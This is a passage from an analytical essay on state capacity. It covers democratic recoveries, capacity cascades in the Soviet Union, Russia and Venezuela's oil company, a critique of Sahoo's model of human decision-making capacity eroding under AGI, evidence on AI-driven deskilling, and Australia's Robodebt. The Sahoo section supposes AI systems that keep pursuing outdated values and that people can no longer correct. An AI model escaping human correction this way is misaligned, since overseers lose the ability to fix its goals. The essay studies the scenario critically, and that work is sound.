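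| Question | How many declines are reversed? | How many recoveries last? |
| Must the country end as a democracy? | No | Yes |
| How long must the recovery last? | No minimum | Five years |
| Result since the mid-1990s | 32 of 46 | 2 of 21 |

Both results can be true, because a country that recovers and declines again three years later is a success in the V-Dem count but a failure in the other. More than half of V-Dem's turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies, where "restored" can mean a return to a milder dictatorship.

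Argentina's history shows how much the definition of a turnaround affects which recoveries are counted. Its democracy score fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 after a military coup in 1966 and was back to 0.57 by 1974. Nord and colleagues count this as a full recovery, although the army seized power again two years later. Argentina returned to democracy in 1983 and has remained a democracy for over forty years, but they don't count this as a turnaround because the recovery began six years after the decline ended, and their limit is five. They acknowledge that the limit is arbitrary, but chose it because most countries hold an election within that time.

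The limit also affects their estimate of speed. In an average turnaround, the decline took 2.9 years and the return, including a pause at the bottom, took 6.1, so recovery was about half as fast as decline. The true difference is probably larger, because the count leaves out every country that stayed at the bottom for more than five years.

The figures from Bianchi and colleagues have problems too. Bianchi and colleagues report that 81.8% of recoveries before 1994 endured, compared with 10.5% of later ones, but these percentages do not match their totals of 19 and 21 cases. Five of the later recoveries were completed only in 2022, when the data end, so it was too early to judge them. Without those five, two of 16 endured, which hardly changes the conclusion. The test is also strict, because a fall of 0.06 is enough to fail it, but V-Dem would not count so small a fall as a new decline. However,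 the two countries that passed, Mali and Malawi, both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

Somer and McCoy's *Alarm or Caution?* (2026) looked only at countries where elected governments had gradually eroded democracy since 1990, and found that just four of 25 had reversed the decline. V-Dem's count also includes coups and foreign occupations, such as Denmark's in the Second World War. Nord and colleagues expect such cases to be easier to reverse, because a parliament that soldiers closed briefly can reopen with most of its knowledge intact. Gradual erosion changes who works in the institutions and what they do, so the narrower count is the better guide to Poland.

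### What gave reformers leverage

Elections gave reformers a chance to rebuild in both Argentina and Poland, but one election was enough only in Argentina, where the president controlled the statistics office. Polish voters removed Law and Justice from government in 2023, then elected a president aligned with the party in 2025. Supporters of a repair may have to win more elections when more offices have to agree to it.

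Courts and foreign bodies could penalize a country for a weak institution, but the penalty did not always fall on the people who kept it weak. The IMF's censure embarrassed the government that had distorted the figures, and that government responded with a somewhat better index. In Poland, Tusk's government wants to change the system but has to pay the compensation that the European Court of Human Rights awards, while Nawrocki can veto the change without his own office paying anything. The European Union released its money largely in return for promises, and so gave up some of its influence before the new laws had passed.

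Professional networks could not force a government to act, but they made recovery much faster once a government wanted it. Argentina's statisticians maintained their skills and a public record of inflation for almost nine years. Their work probably also made it harder for the government to convince people that its figures were right.

Rulers also have to bargain with people whose money or work they need. Somaliland's first governments negotiated with merchants because they had few other sources of revenue. Macri wanted to borrow abroad again, and foreign lenders wanted inflation figures they could believe. But anyone a ruler needs has this leverage, whatever they want to use it for. The Qing court needed Zeng Guofan's army, and provincial leaders used their new importance to keep power. West Germany needed experienced officials, and many former Nazis got their jobs back. A ruler who needed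 few taxpayers and few staff would have less reason to bargain.

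## Can the loss of one capacity bring down the others?

A government that runs short of money may have to bargain with the people who have it, but the shortage can also damage the rest of the state. If the tax office collects too little to pay the judges, some will leave, and the country will lose working courts as well as revenue. This is a capacity cascade, in which the loss of one capacity causes the loss of others.

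Several capacities can also fail at once for a common reason. If an earthquake destroys the tax office and the courthouse, the government has to rebuild both. In a cascade, where the loss of revenue threatens the courts, the government could save them by restoring revenue in time or by borrowing to pay the judges. Annual statistics seldom distinguish a common cause from a cascade, because everything declines either way. The order of the losses is more informative, and so is whether the later losses reverse once the first is repaired.

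### Less revenue, fewer auditors

In the simplest cascade, a government collects less tax and pays its auditors late. Some auditors leave or take bribes, taxpayers see that they can evade tax safely, and revenue falls again.

Such a loop does not have to end in collapse. Suppose that every 1% fall in revenue weakens enforcement enough to cut revenue by a further k% the following year. An initial loss of x then grows to

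x + kx + k²x + … = x / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. If k is 0.5, a loss of 10% ends as a loss of 20%, and if k is 0.8, it ends as a loss of 50%. Only if k is 1 or more does the decline continue until something outside the loop stops it.

A government has some control over k because it can pay its tax officials first, which protects revenue at the expense of schools or roads. It has less control over what taxpayers expect of each other. If people evade tax because their neighbours do, k can be large even when the tax office is fully staffed.

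### The run on the Soviet state

The Soviet government lost most of its income within about a year. In 1991 the republics handed over less than 40% of the tax revenue assigned to the central government, and almost none after the failed coup that August, as Keller reports in *Soviet Union and Republics* (1992). Earlier legal changes had raised the share of tax revenue that belonged to the republics and local governments only from about 45% in 1987 to 49% in 1990. The republics stopped passing on the rest, and the central government could not make them.

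Solnick (1996), in *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China*, compares this kind of collapse to a bank run. Local officials had day-to-day control of state buildings, money and factories. They had obeyed the centre partly because they expected it to punish disobedience. Reforms in the late 1980s gave them more freedom, and some began to treat state property as their own. When nobody punished them, officials who were still loyal learned that the hierarchy might not last, and that they would get nothing if they waited until everyone else had taken a share.

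The Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league, is one of Solnick's examples. It began separating the finances of its levels in 1987, starting with 56 large local organisations, and had almost finished by 1989. By March 1991 some of the businesses its leaders had invested in were commercial giants, and its Lithuanian and Estonian branches had closed or broken away. Solnick's *Stealing the State* gives a similar account of military conscription and the system that assigned graduates to jobs. In a review, the historian Stephen Kotkin objects to the comparison with a bank run because depositors claim their own money, whereas these officials took the state's assets. But the mechanism does not depend on who owns the assets. American Affairs reports that Kotkin and another historian, Vladislav Zubok, themselves describe officials "cannibalizing" the economy, for example by selling state goods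 cheaply to their own partners, who resold them at market prices.

Officials in this cascade could leave as soon as they saw others leaving, even if they were still being paid, which helps to explain why the end came so fast.

A common cause could also have weakened several capacities at once. *Reversing the Soviet Economic Collapse* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) reports that official output fell by 2% in 1990 and was 8% lower in the first quarter of 1991 than a year earlier. A shrinking economy yields less tax under any government, but an 8% fall in output cannot explain why more than 60% of the centre's assigned revenue failed to arrive. Nationalism is a stronger rival explanation, because several republics wanted independence regardless of the state of the central budget.

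China offers some support for Solnick's account. Its leaders gave local officials even more autonomy but continued to monitor them and kept a reputation for disciplining offenders. After 1987 the central government's share of tax revenue held steady at about 30%. Decentralisation alone therefore does not start a run. But China's economy was growing, so local officials also had more to gain by staying loyal.

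Some of the capacity that the Soviet centre lost in the cascade survived in the republics, which kept the tax money and many of the officials who collected it.

### Russia after the crash of 1998

Russia inherited some of these problems, and by the mid-1990s it seemed to be caught in the revenue loop. *When Property Is Theft* (Dolan, 1998), written shortly after the financial crash of August 1998, describes the loop. The government had stopped printing money to cover its deficit, which was more than 7% of national income, and borrowed instead. By 1996 its bonds paid up to 100% a year, so banks lent to the government, and many firms could not afford to borrow and turned to barter. The tax service had trouble tracing barter, so evasion grew and the government had to borrow still more. By 1998 tens of millions of workers had not been paid for months.

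The decline then stopped. In August 1998 the government defaulted on much of its debt and let the rouble fall. By 2000 the federal budget was in surplus. Imports had become expensive, so Russian factories regained customers who paid in cash, and oil prices had more than doubled. The government introduced its flat income tax of 13% only in 2001, so the tax reform cannot have started the recovery.

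Russia could collect this new income because it still had a tax service. Dolan complained that Russia alone employed more officials than the whole Soviet Union had in 1990. He also thought the tax service was arbitrary, imposing absurd penalties on some firms and ignoring others. Russia's loop seems to have worked mainly through taxpayers hiding their transactions, and much less through the loss of staff. Taxpayers can change their behaviour faster than an office can train auditors.

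How Russia raised money may also have helped it recover. Easter's *Politics of Revenue Extraction in Post-Communist States* contrasts Poland, whose leaders made a pact with labour over household incomes, with Russia, whose leaders bargained with elites. A government that depends on a few large companies can lose revenue quickly when they refuse to pay and regain it quickly when they prosper. Russia's recovery owed a lot to luck, because the tax service did not control the price of oil.

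### Venezuela's oil company

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, lost more than half its staff in early 2003. Many of them had joined a general strike that began in December 2002 to force President Hugo Chávez from power. Output fell from 3.2 million barrels a day to 340,000, according to dismissed employees quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* (2003), though other estimates of the low point are higher. The company's president, Alí Rodríguez Araque, said 18,000 of 33,000 employees had gone but that they had abandoned their posts, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (2003).

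The Los Angeles Times' *Venezuela's Oil Workers Moving On* reports that the company lost 75% of its engineers and 70% of its research scientists. Even so, the company's critics estimated that output had recovered to about 2 million barrels a day by March (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Three years after the dismissals, industry experts estimated output at 2.6 million barrels a day, compared with 3.5 million before the strike, while the government claimed 3.2 million.

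Output was still 900,000 barrels a day short by the experts' figures. The dismissals were only one cause. Sand had filled many wells during the shutdown, and an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Venezuela's oil strike may be over, but industry faces high hurdles* thought this had permanently reduced output by 400,000 barrels a day. The government also blamed strikers for damaging equipment. An economist quoted by the Houston Chronicle (2003) said the company had invested too little for five years before the strike. Venezuelan wells lost about 25% of their output a year, so a company that drilled nothing would have kept only 42% after three years. PDVSA kept much more than that, so it was evidently still drilling.

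A cascade would have spread from the oil company to the public budget, because oil supplied half of Venezuela's public revenue (Southeast Missourian, 2003). But oil prices rose, and three years later Chávez had more money to spend than before. He spent much of it on social programmes and foreign aid while wells fell into disrepair.

The long decline in PDVSA's output came later. Caracas Chronicles' *The Revolution Annihilated Oil Workers* (2019) reports that output had fallen constantly since 2012. GEO ExPro's *Before the collapse in oil production, Venezuela saw another collapse* puts output in the late 2010s at about a third of its 1998 level and links the fall to the dismissals, based on accounts from two former employees. The link is plausible because about half of Venezuela's reserves are heavy crude, and nearly all the company's specialists in it had left. At least a dozen of them were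 teaching in Calgary. The government had also blacklisted dismissed employees, which ruled out rehiring them, the easiest way to recover their knowledge.

Nine years is a long delay, however, and in the meantime the government kept diverting money that the wells needed. Later the oil price fell and the United States imposed sanctions. The same government both dismissed the engineers and spent the investment budget, so the two losses partly share a cause. Venezuela is good evidence that a purge damages the organisation itself, but weak evidence that the damage then spreads to the whole state.

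### What happens to states when economies collapse

Individual cases attract attention because they ended badly, but Imam and Temple (2025) also included countries where nothing dramatic happened. Their International Monetary Fund working paper, *State Capacity and Growth Regimes*, used data on 108 developing countries between 1971 and 2016 to examine whether strong states are better protected against economic collapse.

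The study divided the years into five-year periods and classed a period as a collapse if output per head fell by at least 5% over three, four or five years. The other periods counted as growth or stagnation. It also classed each country's state capacity as high or low, using expert ratings of the rule of law, control of territory, impartial administration and spending on public goods. It then counted how often countries moved from one combination of economic outcome and state capacity to another, for a total of 864 moves.

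Imam and Temple find that high capacity had modest benefits. A stagnating country with high capacity had a 17% chance of collapse in the next five years, compared with 29% for one with low capacity. Once a collapse had begun, it continued into the next period in 43% of cases under high capacity and 51% under low capacity. They find clearer benefits from democracy, perhaps because voters can remove failing leaders.

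Their counts are also a rough test of the reverse, whether an economic collapse brings down the state. The table shows what happened to countries that began with high capacity.

| Economy | Periods with high capacity | Low capacity in the next period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 124 | 1 | 1% |
| Stagnation | 35 | 5 | 14% |
| Collapse | 42 | 9 | 21% |

Countries in economic trouble were much more likely to lose state capacity, as we would expect if one loss led to the other. But a civil war could cause both the economic trouble and the loss of capacity, some of these countries may have slipped only from just above the line between high and low capacity to just below it, and the numbers are small. States kept their high capacity after 33 of the 42 economic collapses, so a severe economic shock usually did not bring down the administration.

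Low capacity was not permanent either. Countries moved from low to high 25 times and from high to low 15 times. However, the method assumes that a country's chances depend only on its present condition, not on how it got there, so it cannot detect hysteresis. Missing data also led to two omissions that matter for the revenue loop. The capacity measure excludes the ability to raise tax, and the sample excludes the former Soviet republics.

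### A model of human capacity under AI

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea of a cascade to a future in which governments use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Sahoo argues that visible crises attract more attention than slow risks, so if AI systems amplify whatever attracts attention, governments will keep moving money and analysts from prevention to emergencies. Constant interruptions will drive out experts in prevention. As human judgment becomes slower and scarcer, officials will have more reason to delegate decisions to AI, which will give people even less practice in making them. The AI systems will go on pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, and nobody will be able to correct them.

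The model reduces this to one main equation:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ · D(t) − α · U(t))

C(t) is human decision-making capacity in year t, meaning an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends. D(t) is the degree of delegation, the share of decisions made without human deliberation, from 0 to 1. The erosion rate δ, which Sahoo sets at 0.08, is the share of capacity lost each year when people delegate everything. U(t) is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 otherwise. The disuse rate α, set at 0.09, is the additional share lost in a year of disuse.

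A second equation makes delegation depend on capacity:

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

S(t) is how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing issues. Delegation rises as S rises and as C falls, but Sahoo does not specify the function f.

In Sahoo's simulation, capacity falls below a reversibility threshold after 15 to 20 years. After that, rebuilding it to compete with highly efficient AI would require so much investment that institutions would rationally decline to pay. Sahoo also argues that recovery would be infeasible even with political will, which is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

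### A decline built into the equation

The equation includes two ways to lose capacity but no way to gain it, such as hiring, training or relearning. Capacity stays constant only if people delegate nothing and keep in practice. Otherwise it falls, so it must eventually drop below any threshold.

Sahoo tested the result with slower and faster rates of loss. The threshold came after 40 to 50 years with the slowest rates and after 8 to 12 with the fastest, and Sahoo concludes that it exists regardless of the rates chosen. This is true but of limited use, because we can't learn whether a decline would ever reverse by changing its speed.

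The date is also hard to check, because Sahoo gives no value for the threshold. If people delegated everything and used none of their capacity, 6% of it would remain after 15 years and 2% after 20. If they delegated half their decisions and stayed in practice, 54% would remain after 15 years and 44% after 20. Whether 15 to 20 years is a reasonable estimate depends on where the threshold lies and how quickly delegation spreads.

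The equation may also count some losses twice. Delegation weakens people's judgment largely because they stop practising, yet the equation subtracts one amount for delegation and another for disuse.

### Where the rates come from

Sahoo presents the two rates as estimates from earlier research, but much of the cited research does not seem to fit. Sahoo cites Lewandowsky and colleagues' *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (2009) for the claim that complex skills decline by 10% to 20% a month. That paper is about memory that lasts for seconds and, according to its title, does not decay over time. The source for loss of professional expertise is a 1989 article on a serial reaction time task, which sounds like a laboratory exercise. The source for how much ability organisations lose when people in important roles change is *Feeding the beast*, an essay about superintelligence and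 corporate capitalism.

Sahoo takes its figure of an 8% annual loss from a 1989 book that supposedly tracked the privatisation of British prisons. The book cannot have done so, because Britain's first privately run prison of modern times opened in 1992.

Sahoo also confuses monthly and annual rates. Sahoo reports that people who rely on AI lose 10% to 15% of their ability to correct it each month, then uses this to support an annual rate of 10% to 15%. Monthly losses of that size would compound to between 72% and 86% a year. For disuse, Sahoo converts monthly losses to 8% to 12% a year in one paragraph and to 60% to 95% in the next. These mistakes do not consistently exaggerate the danger, because if the monthly figures were right, collapse would be much faster than in the model.

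The chosen loss rates of 8% and 9% a year may still be roughly right by chance. Measured rates of forgetting in organisations range from almost nothing in a stable engineering firm to 39% a year in an aircraft factory with frequent layoffs. The chosen rates fall within that range, as would many others.

### The budget test

Sahoo also tests the cascade on the United States federal budget. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term capability fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. Its share of total federal spending supposedly fell from 86% to 52%.

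These figures cannot all be right. If $150 billion were 86% of the total, the federal government would have spent about $174 billion in 2007. It spent about $2.7 trillion, so $150 billion was roughly 5%. Perhaps Sahoo meant the share of prevention and crisis spending combined. In that case, crisis spending grew from about $24 billion to $85 billion, while the combined total hardly changed.

Even with corrected percentages, the test would be weak evidence about capacity. Congress may have cut prevention by choice, and a smaller budget does not show that an agency has forgotten how to do its work. Governments also delegated few decisions to AI during most of those years, so the budget could at best support the part of the argument about crises.

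### Adding a rebuild rate

A single extra term, the rebuild rate r, shows how much depends on recovery:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 + r − δ · D(t) − α · U(t))

Capacity stops growing when it reaches its full level. The table uses an illustrative r of 5% and Sahoo's rates for the losses. The percentages in brackets are the capacity left after 20 years, starting from full capacity.

| Delegation and practice | Sahoo's equation | With a 5% rebuild rate |
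|---|---|---|
| Half delegated, people in practice | −4% a year (44%) | +1% a year (100%) |
| All delegated, people kept in practice | −8% a year (19%) | −3% a year (54%) |
| Half delegated, capacity unused | −13% a year (6%) | −8% a year (19%) |
| All delegated, capacity unused | −17% a year (2%) | −12% a year (8%) |

With these rates, people who stay in practice could delegate up to 62.5% of decisions without losing capacity overall. Without practice, their capacity would fall by 4% a year even if they delegated nothing. Practice therefore matters more than the exact amount of delegation.

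Recovery could still be very slow. At 1% a year, an institution that had fallen to half its capacity would need about 70 years to return to full strength. If it stopped delegating and kept its people in practice, it would need about 14. The rebuild rate, r, may not stay at 5%, because growth depends on how many capable people remain, as in the inspectorate that ran short of trainers. If those people stop teaching, r could fall to zero. Sahoo's equation would then be correct, but Sahoo would need to show that r does fall to zero.

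### The proposed remedies

Sahoo doubts that ordinary safeguards would be enough. One is a register in which people can contest AI decisions. Sahoo argues that such a register could do harm, because an institution might point to it while rejecting nearly every complaint. In the simulation, ordinary safeguards delay the threshold from about 18 years to about 25. Sahoo proposes four stronger measures:

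- Constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which only a supermajority could change and which governments could not spend on emergencies.
- A requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions, even if AI would decide faster.
- Separate forums in which regions, economic sectors and generations continually debate what AI systems should aim for.
- Barriers between the economy, politics and culture, such as capital controls and limits on political speech by companies.

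In Sahoo's results, protected budgets alone delay the threshold to about 38 years, and all four measures together let capacity recover. But the published equation does not allow capacity to rise, so the simulation must include something the paper does not explain. The equation also has no terms for forums or barriers, so readers cannot check how much either contributes.

Required deliberation has the best support, because it would give people practice and the argument for it does not depend on Sahoo's exact rates. Protected budgets could keep posts funded, but they would not stop experienced analysts from leaving or ensure that anyone did useful work. They would also protect bad agencies as much as good ones. Capital controls and limits on political speech would have major drawbacks, and this model is too weak to justify them.

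### Data that would settle the rates

Sahoo suggests several signs of declining capacity, including shorter tenure among prevention experts and fewer human challenges to AI recommendations. But challenges could also become rarer because the AI has improved. Researchers could tell the difference by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many of those errors officials catch.

To measure the rates, researchers would need similar offices that delegate different shares of their work to AI. Every year, officials in each office would handle a sample of cases without AI, and independent experts would mark the results without knowing which office they came from. To separate δ from α, researchers would compare offices that delegate everything but give their staff regular practice with offices that delegate everything and give none. They would also have to record who left, to separate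 turnover from individual forgetting. To measure r, they would return some offices to manual work and see how quickly performance improved.

Sahoo calls for more than 30 years of data from at least ten organisations, but a shorter study could answer part of the question. Sahoo's equation predicts a loss of about 12% in three years in an office that delegates half its decisions and keeps its staff in practice. With a rebuild rate of 5%, there would be no loss.

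Finding a threshold would take longer, because researchers would need offices that had lost different amounts of capacity and then seriously tried to rebuild. American agencies could provide some early cases, although AI did not cause most of their losses. By early 2026 the Institute of Education Sciences had kept about 11% of its staff and the Office of Personnel Management about 65%. If a later government gives both agencies the money and authority to recover, researchers could compare their progress to see whether the deeper loss only takes longer to repair or cannot be repaired by ordinary means.

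## What happens to human skill when machines do the work

Researchers have begun to measure what happens to people's skills when AI does part of their work, but so far they have mostly studied doctors, programmers and students. An institution could lose skill in three ways. Experienced staff may stop using a skill and lose it, though regular practice might prevent this. New staff may never learn it because a machine does the work they would have learned on, in which case their training has to change. Or the institution may stop employing anyone who has the skill, and then practice and training won't help until it hires such people again.

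### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) asked whether doctors who had become used to such a tool did worse without it. The 19 doctors they studied, at four Polish centres, had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

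In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in only 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was statistically significant and remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the patients may have changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. This freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even with equally skilled doctors.

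The results with the AI switched on give some support to this explanation. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved on their own before the tool was introduced. Either their skills had declined by more than the tool could make up for, or fewer patients had adenomas.

Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the centres switched the AI on or off by date and the doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it. Romańczyk suggested to Fortune (2025) that the doctors had come to rely on the tool too much. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may look less carefully when the AI is off. Such a habit might fade much faster than a lost skill would return.

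A Norwegian trial tested what happens after AI is permanently withdrawn. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
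|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's performance changed significantly between the start and the end. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size seems unlikely in Norway, although the two studies used different measures.

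Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. It may also be that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the tool, since it did not help them find more polyps. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small change in their skills.

Other research on colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but it studied only six. A 2026 review of clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in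 only one study, the Polish one.

### Pilots who forget where they are

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they rarely did so at work. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed.

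Manual skill can become less precise. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often than short-haul pilots, strayed further from the correct path. This result fits a lack of practice, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The difficulty with mental tasks is the more worrying finding for government work. A benefits officer's job consists largely of keeping track of a case, deciding what to do next and noticing when a figure cannot be right, with no equivalent of handling the controls.

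### Learning it a second time

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s by memorising lists of meaningless syllables and then learning the same lists again. He calculated the savings as

savings = (T1 − T2) / T1

where T1 is the time he needed at first and T2 the time he needed later. He saved about a third of the time after one day and still about a fifth after a month, even though he could no longer recite the lists. One man's memory for syllables is a poor guide to how long an auditor would need, but later research has found savings in many other tasks.

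An agency that has kept its experienced people should be able to recover quite quickly from a period of heavy automation, provided they have real cases to work on and somebody to correct their mistakes. This advantage disappears when those people leave, because their successors never learned the skills in the first place. Turnover is also a major factor in organisational forgetting.

### Novices who ask for the answer

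The evidence that AI can harm learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts forget, because several studies randomly assigned people to use AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some students at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4 for maths practice. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), unrestricted access raised students' practice scores by 48%, but they then scored 17% lower than students without AI on an exam everyone took unaided.

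Another group of students used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of solutions, which largely removed the harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this result does not show that these students learned more than they would have without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a situation closer to learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

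The group that used AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned. Using the AI assistant therefore weakened people's ability to find errors, which they would need to check its work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. People who had the AI write everything, came to rely on it for the second task or repeatedly asked it to fix their code averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked for explanations or only asked it conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86%. But each pattern included only two to seven people. They also chose how to use the AI themselves, so the more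 curious programmers may have learned more anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment in which people solved fraction problems with or without AI for about ten minutes, then did three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Among the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

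However, people who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the fraction problems, compared with 77% for the group without access. The AI can hardly have helped people who didn't use it, so they must have been more able or more determined to begin with, although their scores on an easy test beforehand were similar. Such differences probably also explain some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

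The randomized comparisons do not have this problem, but most are very short. Shen and Tamkin, like Liu and colleagues, tested people within minutes, and a programmer who did badly on the quiz might have caught up in a week. In one longer trial, Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic, and those who had used ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower.

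### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found either no harm or a clear benefit. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's work while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards.

In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without AI. Most of those who used it asked for explanations. The few who had it write the essay for them handed in better essays that day, but wrote no better than the control group without it a week later.

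How the students spent their time may explain part of the benefit. They were allowed to finish early, but those with AI studied for as long as the others on average, spending less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. An official expected to handle more cases per day would not have that extra time to read and search.

The largest trial is Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, which covered 7,200 students. The researchers helped instructors design AI tools for their own courses and randomly chose which classes would use them first. They compared exam results with those from earlier years. In classes with the tools, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations relative to the other classes, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about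 the 60th or slightly higher. The margin of error was wide, extending almost to zero.

Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting an answer. This trial and the Turkish experiment had two researchers in common, and their results are compatible. AI seems to harm learning when it replaces the effort of working something out and to help when it supports that effort.

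Evidence from workplaces is more mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior lawyers did not. If that pattern is common, such tools would do less to build the skills of junior staff, who most need to learn.

### An office that still looks capable

An institution may not notice any of this as long as the AI keeps working. Capability masking is the concealment of lost human ability by output that an automated system keeps producing. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how it could develop in five steps, which a benefits office can illustrate:

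1. AI drafts decisions that look as good as those of the staff.
2. Managers conclude that the office no longer needs as many people who can decide cases.
3. They stop hiring juniors and come to depend on the company that supplies the AI.
4. The remaining staff spend more time checking drafts, experienced officers retire, and nobody has learned enough to succeed them.
5. Many other offices do the same, so there are few trained people left to recruit.

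Rohde calls this work a conceptual synthesis and does not measure how often people lose skills this way. Most of the evidence comes from software development. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had sped them up. The trial supports the claim that people misjudge what AI does for them, but it did not test whether anyone had lost a skill. AI coding tools have also improved since then.

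*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a small example of AI help masking individuals' unaided ability. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles performed better with it than they later did alone. Afterwards, they also solved fewer puzzles per minute than people who had not asked (3.42 against 3.86), though weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help.

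Part of Rohde's argument depends on AI remaining unreliable, so that organisations keep needing the people they have let go. But better AI would also mask the loss of skill more completely, because the office would see fewer failures. It would then discover the loss only when the supplier withdrew the system, the law changed or an unusual case came up.

An office's staff figures can be misleading. Suppose an office employs 300 people, hires 10 a year and keeps each for 30 years, so average experience is 15 years. It then hires nobody for ten years because AI does the junior work. The office shrinks to 200 people, but their average experience rises to 20 years, which makes the workforce look stronger. If it goes back to hiring 10 people a year, it will stay at 200 for another twenty years. By then nobody will have more than 20 years' experience, and the office will need ten more years to return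 to its original size and mix of experience.

Government agencies are already making plans that carry this risk. The US personnel office, for example, cut staff expecting technology to replace some of their work. But most evaluations of AI in government have measured time saved. In 2025, the British government reported that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial did not test what they could do without it, so it could not have detected masking.

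### Robodebt

Australia automated a large administrative task and then had to reverse the change. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, checks whether people who receive benefits have reported their earnings correctly. Officers used to review mismatches with tax records individually, about 20,000 a year, and could ask employers for payslips. In 2016 the government introduced an automated system, later known as Robodebt, that could start 20,000 reviews a week.

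Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When people did not supply old payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman was unemployed for half the year and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$13,000 as unreported income from her time on benefits, although she had reported everything correctly.

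The government no longer had officers review each case and check with the employer, and it expected recipients to prove that they owed nothing. People who received the demands were among the first to see the mistake, because many still had their payslips or bank statements. They collected their stories on a website called #NotMyDebt. Some Centrelink staff also warned their superiors.

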